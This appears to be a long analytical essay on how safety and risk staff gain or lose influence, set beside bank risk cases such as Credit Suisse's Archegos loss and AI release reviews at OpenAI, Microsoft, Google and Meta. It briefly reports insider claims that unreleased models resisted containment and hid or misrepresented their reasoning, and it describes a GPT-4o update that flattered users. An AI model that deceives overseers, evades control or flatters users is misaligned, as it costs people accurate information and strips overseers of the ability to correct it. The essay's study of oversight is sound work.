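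External approval cut mortgage defaults by more than half at the bank Berg studied, so it can work in some settings. The bank's risk managers usually answered within a day or two, and they checked individual loans for problems that the loan officers had little incentive to find.

### Tools that made risk managers influential

A bank's risk managers often can't build their advice into a compiler, so they depend more on whether colleagues listen. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2014) draws on a five-year study of two UK banks, which a version for managers, *How experts gain influence*, calls Saxon and Anglo. The banks' risk groups were equally influential in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise.

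The researchers attribute this to four skills. Influential risk managers looked for important issues whose risks nobody had yet considered, and made tools for dealing with them, such as quarterly risk reports. They also drew on other people's expertise and helped decision makers understand complicated material. Saxon's group was good at all four, and Anglo's at only some.

Working with the people who will use a tool can make them more willing to adopt it. *Do they look to you?* (2013), a summary of the research, describes a risk group that was designing templates for scenario planning, in which managers consider how the business would cope with different possible futures. The group gave early versions to division heads, who discussed them with their senior staff, sent comments, and could see their influence on the final versions.

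The group gave up some control over the design in exchange for managers who understood the templates and had a stake in them. Saxon's risk managers also kept some independence because they still looked for new issues themselves, which is useful if managers would rather not discuss their largest risks.

The study explains how risk managers gained influence, but not whether their banks lost less money as a result. Risk managers can become popular by giving either useful warnings or convenient advice. Even useful advice may not reduce a company's total risk. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, argue that good risk management adds value by letting firms take on riskier projects. An AI safety team that made agents more reliable might similarly encourage its company to give those agents access to customers' bank accounts.

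Sharing the design of a test is also risky, because a manager who helps choose the scenarios can ask for milder ones, as happened at Credit Suisse.

### How Credit Suisse's risk staff accommodated a client

In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the firm's findings, based on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records.

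Archegos used contracts called swaps to make large bets on share prices while putting down a small deposit, or *margin*. In 2019 it asked Credit Suisse for lower margins and pointed out that another bank required less. Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when the shares rose, so if Archegos put down $7.50 on $100 of shares and their value doubled, the deposit covered less than 4% of the new value.

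Two teams were responsible for monitoring the risk. Prime Services Risk set the margins and dealt directly with Archegos. It belonged to the business that earned money from the client, and the PRA, a British regulator, calls it a "first line function". The second team, Credit Risk Management, was independent of the business and set limits on the bank's potential losses. When the head of Prime Services Risk died unexpectedly in 2020, the business replaced him with an executive who had spent several years selling services to Archegos and had no background in running a risk team.

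The bank set one limit on Archegos's *potential exposure*, an estimate of the most it could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the most unlikely cases. It set another on the estimated loss in a simulated market fall. Archegos repeatedly exceeded both:

| Date | Size of the breach | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was over ten times the $20 million limit | Independent risk staff asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margins, and it said yes |
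| July 2020 | The simulated loss was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | The two sides discussed a new margin system but never introduced it |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million | The business asked to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" simulation with a milder "Bad Week", and risk staff agreed |
| September 2020 | The simulated loss was nearly twice the limit even in a "Bad Week" | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
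| February 2021 | Archegos was still over both limits | Risk staff raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |

Risk staff raised the limits just after downgrading Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidance for clients with the new rating allowed a potential exposure of only $10 million.

Some employees did object. In autumn 2020, the independent analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that Prime Services Risk was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly. When they raised the problem with the team, the team said it was making progress. More senior risk staff did not press the matter urgently.

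In February 2021, the independent team suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which was spare money Archegos already held at the bank. That month, software engineers also told the head of Prime Services Risk that Archegos would owe an extra $3 billion if its swaps followed the same rules as its other investments at the bank. Paul Weiss found no evidence that he told the independent team this. He asked an analyst to devise more forgiving rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion.

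Archegos ignored the proposal. Between March 11 and 19 the bank paid it $2.4 billion in gains on its investments, with the approval of both risk teams. The bank owed Archegos this money, but it also had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice. The business had cited this right as a reason not to worry, yet regarded using it as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. Archegos defaulted on March 26.

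This is an example of *capture*, in which reviewers come to judge a proposal by the interests or assumptions of the people they review. A former salesman's wish to keep his client is unsurprising, but the independent team's conduct is more worrying because the team was supposed to correct for that. Paul Weiss concluded that its staff "adopted the business's justifications" for the breaches. At one point they argued for a temporary exception to another limit because a sudden increase in margins might damage the relationship with Archegos.

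The loss had other causes besides capture. The bank had cut staff, so each analyst had more clients to cover. Its risk committees saw figures that were four to six weeks old. Both teams doubted the potential-exposure estimates because the bank had recently changed how it calculated them. Archegos probably misled the bank about the size of its investments elsewhere. The two heads of the division each thought someone else was in charge of the American swaps business. The board had some reason to favor an account that blamed managers for failing to warn it, although Credit Suisse accepted the report's findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021).

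### Do helpers learn more or object less?

At Credit Suisse, the team closest to the business knew about the $3 billion and did not pass the information on. Its close, regular contact with Archegos gave it information that the independent team did not have, but apparently also made it less willing to act. A safety engineer who works inside a product team could similarly be the first to learn of a problem and then keep it within the team.

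The claim that safety staff learn more by acting as helpers rests mainly on testimony and plausible reasoning. Staff at Netflix and Google describe engineers who willingly adopted security tools, but they do not count the problems that engineers reported and would otherwise have hidden. Google's measured success came from preventing mistakes and collecting data automatically, so it depended little on anyone's willingness to report problems. The study of the two UK banks is based on years of research inside them, but it concerns influence rather than learning.

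There is also no general measurement of whether helpers stop objecting. Paul Weiss based its account of Credit Suisse on internal records as well as interviews, which makes it stronger evidence than one person's recollection. The Federal Reserve similarly criticised risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank for collaborating with managers instead of challenging them. But investigators examined both banks because they had gone badly wrong. If a friendly risk manager talks a trader out of a bad deal, there is no loss to investigate. Some AI ethics staff say they adopt business arguments to win support, which could be a sensible tactic or an early stage of capture.

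Neither claim has evidence as good as Berg's on how a gatekeeper affected loan defaults. An AI developer could start to gather such evidence by randomly giving some product teams a safety engineer who only advises and others one who can refuse. Besides counting objections, the developer would need auditors to look for dangers left in the finished products and ask when each safety engineer had learned of them. Counts alone would make an adviser who fixes eight of ten dangers during design and objects to the other two look more timid than a gatekeeper who objects to all ten.

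A company can make it harder for friendly relations to weaken its rules. At Google, the compiler rejects unsafe code automatically, so an engineer can't rely on a good working relationship to get it accepted, although she might persuade a colleague to grant an exemption. Separating helpers from the people who set limits is also useful, but Credit Suisse already had an independent team before its loss, and that team still gave way. The bank later imposed strict deadlines for correcting breaches. A deadline lets a junior analyst insist on action without first convincing her superiors that an important client is dangerous.

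## What AI ethics and safety staff report about their influence

Credit Suisse's independent risk staff could set limits on the bank's business but gave way when the business exceeded them. AI ethics staff, by contrast, often report that they warn a product team its system is easy to misuse and the team launches it anyway, because nobody has to follow their recommendations.

AI ethics staff, whose work companies also call "responsible AI", look for harms such as biased results, toxic output and misuse. Researchers have interviewed them far more often than they have interviewed the people who test models for catastrophic dangers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry handle the harms that ethics staff look for.

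### Two explanations for low influence

An ethics team may lose influence because it holds up launches. Product teams resent the delay, tell it less the next time, and stop listening. Or it may never have had any authority, in which case product teams will ignore it whether it is strict or helpful. The goodwill explanation and the authority explanation lead to different predictions:

| Question | If refusals use up goodwill | If the team never had authority |
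|---|---|---|
| Who avoids the team? | Mainly colleagues it has refused or delayed, or who have heard about a refusal | Also colleagues who have never dealt with it |
| What happens to a team that only gives advice? | Colleagues consult it early and tell it more | Colleagues still ignore it when its advice is inconvenient |
| What happens when executives make its review compulsory? | More staff hide or disguise their work | More releases reach the team, and it changes more of them |

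A company should encourage its ethics team to refuse less if the goodwill explanation is right, but this will achieve little if the authority explanation is right, in which case the company should give the team some power over launches.

Both could be partly true, because a team without authority depends on goodwill for almost everything. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed a woman for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) who had done ethics work at several technology companies and worried about taking up too much of the engineers' time. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," she said. Annoying an engineer would have mattered less if she had been able to require a reply.

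### Staff with no power over the product

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, in roles that included engineering, law and product management. In late 2019, 14 of them worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official duties. When they raised a problem, their colleagues often did not know whose responsibility it was. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some interviewees would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

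Volunteers probably had no formal power to refuse launches, so they are unlikely to have lost their influence by doing so. By 2023, more companies had official roles and procedures for responsible AI, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. Later studies are therefore a better test of whether an official team has more influence.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States between February and July 2023. They worked at eight companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees. One applied scientist, whose company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major launch three months before it was due and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

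The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike measurements, fixes can remove a feature or delay a launch. In one dispute, an ethics team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive requests. The product team saw handling them as an exciting selling point and kept the feature, though it accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Two interviewees said staff had already known about some of the problems that made the news after a generative AI release.

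Some AI ethics and safety staff did not want to make the final decision. One applied scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought that product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others also saw their job as providing good information. If a company gave these people a veto, they might seldom use it.

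### Launch dates, targets and careers

Ali and colleagues found that most product teams were friendly. They conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. One interviewee said that colleagues were happy to take part in her work. Another, who had left a large technology company, said that nobody was hostile but that teams might tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

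The ethics staff had their colleagues' sympathy but still could not get them to act, which is hard to reconcile with the goodwill explanation. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fix, and their superiors judged them on whether they launched on schedule.

Companies also set numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, which rarely include ethics. One doctoral student interned for three months at a company that earned money by keeping users engaged. His team wanted to add features that would slow users down, and had to show that the company would lose more money without them. He did not think he had seen evidence strong enough to show this while he was there. Product managers seldom have to prove that leaving out a feature they want would be a disaster.

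The same student had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations, which many software companies see as a way to stay flexible, cut ethics staff off from the people they have spent months getting to know. A safety team can survive a reorganisation more easily if the release process requires its approval, because the next product manager will need that approval too.

Some interviewees feared for their own careers. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He had realised that if a serious problem emerged around a launch, he would probably be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He said the people who have to tell a team to cancel a launch are often too junior to make that decision. Other interviewees thought speaking up was riskier for women and people of colour.

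Dave's account gives the goodwill explanation some support, since it suggests that objecting can do harm. But much of the harm falls on the person who objects, who may then object less, as risk staff at HBOS might have done after Paul Moore's dismissal. Ali and colleagues may have heard from an unusual group, because many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

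### Ignoring a team that helps

A team that offers help and refuses nothing provides the most direct test of the two explanations. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a team much like this at a technology organisation in 2023. The team coached data scientists, explained each step, answered questions and provided templates for assessing risks. The researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, interviewed five people and spoke informally with two others. They took notes on about 22 hours of observation because the organisation did not allow recordings.

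The data scientists mostly ignored the help. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation when filling in a template for a system's design. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if someone made her. Another team completed them after finishing its work, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

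The data scientists in this account had client deadlines and did not think the risks applied to their work. Nobody was avoiding a refusal. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news stories had led the data scientists to associate AI ethics with race and gender, and so to overlook dangers such as privacy violations. The account covers only one organisation, and the researchers could not see conversations outside the meetings. But it shows that a supportive team that does nothing to drive colleagues away can still fail to get their attention.

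Better persuasion might help. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to invent stories about harm that a person's own project could cause. In one story, a building's maintenance system detects that few people use the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment did not test whether participants later changed a product or consulted anyone.

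Some staff do not know of any ethics team they could consult. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The researchers interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said he had not needed to, because each team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company, and his part of its business, for racial bias in their algorithms.

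Other product managers assume that someone else has already checked. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in the technology industry. One described the many teams and layers of bureaucracy a product passes through before launch, and said he was "just trusting" that his colleagues had approved the AI tool he was using. Similarly, the traders may have taken less care once their bank had a chief risk officer. This can happen even if a safety team never refuses a request.

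Ethics staff and engineers tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product launches. Product managers were more likely to describe their role as maintaining "guardrails", standards that more senior managers had set. An ethics specialist could therefore spend weeks trying to persuade a product manager who does not believe she can make the decision.

Ethics staff who wait for product teams to invite them may also miss the projects that most need their help. In both the Ali and Ahlawat studies, ethics staff worked most closely with product teams that already cared about ethics. Some stopped dealing with indifferent teams altogether. The indifferent teams may have had the riskiest products, but the ethics staff had no way to make them cooperate.

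### How many describe avoidance

Direct reports of colleagues avoiding or obstructing a review are rare. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, five of the 26 interviewees described something of this kind, one of them in two forms. Adding the clearest examples from the other studies gives this list:

| What happened | Who described it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics team | Four interviewees in the Ahlawat study | Poor organisation in some cases; in others, frustration with ethics staff who told product teams what was right |
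| Product teams kept some release dates secret | One interviewee in the Ahlawat study | Pressure to release new technology quickly |
| Product teams did not give ethics staff test access that matched the live product | One of the same four interviewees | Testing was a low priority |
| A director never consulted the fairness team | The director himself, in the Ali study | He saw no need |
| A team filled in its risk assessment after the work was done | Observed by Nahar and colleagues | It wanted to show clients that it had complied |

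Only one interviewee clearly linked the behaviour to resentment of the ethics team, an engineer who said product teams had objected to outsiders telling them "what's right on our platform". That complaint is about interference in general, which could include unwelcome advice as well as refusals. None of the people quoted in these studies describes a product team seeking out a more lenient reviewer.

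Late consultation was more common. Several of Ali's interviewees said product teams often came to them near the end of a project, when the model was already trained and changes were expensive. One, a philosopher by training, thought early involvement would remove most of the tension, but wondered why teams came so late. The teams might have been putting off a refusal, or might not have thought about ethics until they had to fill in a form about it, and the interviews don't show which.

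The figure of five out of 26 can't be used to estimate how often staff avoid review, because the researchers asked about obstacles in general and some interviewees may have had examples they did not mention. Ethics staff also cannot report a feature that a product team successfully hid from them. Product managers could, and Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. About 77% said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like made it harder to use generative AI responsibly, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. But the challenges in the published results do not include delays or refusals by an ethics team, so the survey does not show how common those problems were.

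A company could use its own records to check whether refusals lead product teams to avoid the ethics team. If they do, teams that were refused should submit fewer features over the next year than similar teams that were approved, while launching just as many. None of these studies makes this comparison, or compares ethics teams that refuse often with ones that rarely refuse.

### What gives ethics staff more influence

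Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff influenced product teams in three ways. The most effective was to argue that the law required a change. One interviewee said that if a single company lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also presented harms as faults in the product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers, so product managers have their own reasons to fix it. In a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election, ethics staff gained temporary power because executives wanted problems fixed and let them act quickly.

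The lawyer's influence is evidence for the authority explanation. She can refuse more firmly than anyone else in the company, and product teams obey her because ignoring her could lead to a lawsuit. The study did not examine whether managers also hide features from lawyers, so her refusals may have led managers to hide features without the ethics staff noticing.

These arguments lead ethics staff to concentrate on problems that already interest regulators or affect many customers. The researchers call this "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of launching the simplest version of a product that works. A product manager on an ethics team said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance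 because so few users would notice. At another company, staff who had worked on explaining the system's decisions to users moved to legal compliance.

A safety team that always appeals to product quality may struggle when a danger mainly affects people who are not customers. Customers will complain if a shopping agent buys the wrong shoes, but they are less likely to complain that it could help a criminal defraud strangers, which they may never find out.

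Making a review compulsory can reduce the need for persuasion. One interviewee had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part in an optional review, before executives made such reviews mandatory. Once product teams expected a review, they had to think about possible harms beforehand, much as Berg thinks loan officers did when a risk manager was going to see their applications. The ethics staff also gained more power in negotiations, though product teams continued to resist some changes. The staff's accounts do not suggest that compulsory review led product teams to hide their work, but the staff had reason to view the process favourably because they had just gained it.

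The survey by Smith and colleagues also links support from leadership with more safety work. They asked respondents about eight practices, such as protecting private data, testing for bias, and adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a respondent had adopted a practice were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high. Where the company had a policy on generative AI, the odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high.

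Odds compare the people who do something with the people who don't, so odds 14 times as high do not mean that adversarial testing was 14 times as common. If 3% of respondents without a policy did such testing (odds of 3 to 97), odds 14 times as high would mean that about 30% of those with a policy did it, roughly ten times the share. A company that cares about safety may also write a policy and test its systems without one causing the other. The answers are self-reported. Respondents worked in industries from retail to healthcare, and only about half were product managers by title. Google funded the study.

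Some practitioners want the power to veto, which goes further than compulsory review. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should organise its ethics work. Several recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, available to people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising, and they were not describing companies that had tried one.

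### Fears at Anthropic and OpenAI

There does not seem to be a comparable interview study of safety staff at the developers of the most capable models. Unlike the ethics staff, these safety staff have a formal place in the release process, and their companies' public frameworks describe what they must assess. They also look for dangers that could harm executives as much as anyone else, which may make executives more willing to listen. But formal procedures do not necessarily let safety staff decide whether a model is released. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI at 75% for setting out how it decides whether to deploy a model, under a framework in which leaders are only "informed by" the safety group's recommendations.

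The most recent testimony comes from a November 24 Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

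Researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These concerns are about how executives respond to warnings, so they fit the authority explanation better. A friendlier relationship with product teams would help these employees little if executives ignored both groups.

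OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

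The article is better evidence of what some employees feared than of how much influence safety staff had. Its sources were anonymous and may not have been typical. Not all of them worked at the two companies, and those who did were not necessarily on safety teams. The models they worried about had not been released, so executives had not yet made the choice the sources feared. Anthropic's delay is an example of security concerns changing a schedule, but the company chose that example itself and did not say who asked for the delay or whether anyone opposed it.

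## Releases that bypassed or overrode a safety review

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 with users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. Court testimony, news reports and the companies' own statements describe about ten other cases in which somebody avoided, overrode or weakened a review. An executive or a partner company usually made the decision. Employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice changed a product without review, but no public account suggests a safety team had refused them anything.

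### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI both release products built on OpenAI's models, and they created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models. According to Microsoft, they established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft says they followed this process for GPT-4.

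Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft did not tell users which model they were talking to. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings.

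It is unclear who at OpenAI knew. The summary says that Microsoft did not inform OpenAI's leadership at the time, but somebody at OpenAI must have known about the plan, because OpenAI advised against it. OpenAI's directors apparently found out by accident. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

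Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The complaint doesn't show which model wrote the reply, but it gave Microsoft a warning that its chatbot could be hostile to users. A joint review of the test might have given someone the job of reading such complaints. About three months later, the new Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

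Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the Indian test in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. TechCrunch reported that she thought the risk was small but the precedent mattered. If companies skip a review whenever they believe a model is harmless, the review can't catch a model they have misjudged.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but some of her testimony did not help him. She said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She had also signed the letter asking OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman after it fired him in November 2023. She said she had feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

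OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft again before the Bing chatbot's public launch in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had described the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft seems to have heard the advice and launched anyway. There is no sign that this launch skipped the joint board.

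If OpenAI did advise against the Indian test, this is the closest public case to people bypassing a safety team that said no. But Microsoft's product staff were dealing with another company, and they could launch without its help because they already had the model. An engineer inside OpenAI releasing something without approval would have had to get past her own managers.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

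According to TBPN Digest (2025), Altman claimed in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "controversial enhancements" to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another OpenAI director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

This account is second-hand, and it omits what the enhancements were and whether OpenAI released the other two without approval. Altman may have misunderstood how far the reviews had got. Toner herself made a broader claim in a May 2024 podcast, quoted in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024). She said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", so they could hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

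OpenAI replied that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to the subject. It pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that the directors did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion is about the directors' motives and doesn't address whether Altman's statements about the safety reviews were accurate.

Toner and McCauley reportedly felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky GPT models were, and the directors had spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add. Asking for proof of three approvals did not require technical knowledge, but Toner could ask only because somebody had told her about the enhancements.

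### Murati's testimony about a skipped review

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar account under oath. In a video deposition that the court heard on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

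Murati testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and that his account did not match Altman's. AI Directory reported that she then made sure the model went through the board anyway. If she is right, somebody tried to avoid a review and failed because a colleague senior enough to question the chief executive checked his account with one other person.

News reports disagree about some details. A Business Insider article, reposted as Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, says McCauley testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Altman had made the claim before its launch in India. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after Microsoft's Indian test, so the article has probably merged two events. McCauley may have learned about the conversation from Murati or from a colleague's notes, in which case her testimony does not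 independently support Murati's.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati had, suggesting to an expert witness that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's evidence contradicts this if both meant the same model. The witness was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

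Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers later accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during cross-examination. Neither statement gives a different account of what Altman told Murati.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers chose which of Altman's former colleagues to question. Murati now runs another competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she testified under penalty of perjury about a conversation she had taken part in, and named a third person who could have contradicted her. Her account is therefore stronger evidence than most newspaper reports about OpenAI, which rely on anonymous sources.

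An executive who says that the lawyers have granted an exemption avoids the responsibility that comes with openly overriding a safety board, and colleagues are less likely to argue. OpenAI also relied on an exemption when it described GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model", but outsiders could see that reason and dispute it.

False claims of this kind could also affect how other employees treat reviews. McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors had heard about a "toxic culture" in which people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. In the published reports, she gave no example of an engineer who avoided a review as a result. Her claim is consistent with the research on security policies, which found that employees complied more where top management was committed to the rules.

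### When a launch went ahead despite reviewers' doubts

In March 2023, two reviewers on Google's responsible innovation team recommended against launching the chatbot Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, The New York Times, 2023). The team's director, Jen Gennai, reportedly removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

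Gennai disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She also said Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should proceed. Senior leaders made that decision, and Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, Bloomberg, 2023) described internal tests in which Bard gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. One employee begged colleagues in an internal message not to launch Bard.

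The two reviewers were able to examine Bard and submit a written objection, but their superior, Gennai, could edit it before it reached the executives who made the decision. Google could have fixed this by also sending the executives the reviewers' original document.

OpenAI's safety staff were short of time to test GPT-4o in May 2024. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) interviewed employees for The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*. Some said the company had pressed them to finish new tests for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

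OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. By this account, OpenAI did carry out the review and so did not bypass it. However, a review rushed to meet a deadline can miss safety problems, as can happen with drugs approved just before a deadline.

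### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and could encourage people who were angry or confused. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

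Before such an update, staff ran safety tests and automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming. Experienced testers also talked to the model to see whether it behaved well. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

The automated results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of them identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not check for it. OpenAI launched the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

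The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same tendency influenced both the model's training and the test results. A larger test would probably have given the company more confidence in a bad update.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, reports that staff called the version HH and that users who had it in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour tried it and thought it was too eager to please, but OpenAI released it because of the test results. OpenAI's own explanation had cited positive signals from users, and the later report suggests that one of them, daily return, was also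 good for business.

This was a mild override. The testers had expressed doubts without refusing anything, and OpenAI's managers weighed those doubts and made the wrong decision. They had no rule for how much weight to give a tester's impression. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. This gives uneasy testers a stronger position, although somebody still has to decide which impressions are serious enough to block a launch.

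### How Meta changed its reviews

In 2025, Meta began to replace much of its human review with an automated system. Allyn and Bond (2025) described the plan in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, based on internal documents. Specialists had previously examined new features of apps such as Instagram for risks to privacy, children and the wider public, and had to approve each one before launch. Under the plan, AI would handle up to 90% of these assessments.

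A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an immediate decision, which lists the risks the AI has identified and what the team has to do about them before launch. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the product team asks them to.

Meta said the change would speed up decisions and free its specialists for new and complex problems. It also said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's decisions. But the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more features with less scrutiny would create greater risks.

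Meta's management had the right to change the process, so nobody bypassed a review here. Instant decisions also remove the delay that led many office workers to break security rules, so product teams may submit features they would once have kept quiet about. But the decisions depend on the teams' answers to the questionnaire, and teams may be tempted to change those answers after an unwelcome result, as the European bank's loan officers were. They could do so unnoticed if the form allows revisions and the auditors don't look at earlier versions.

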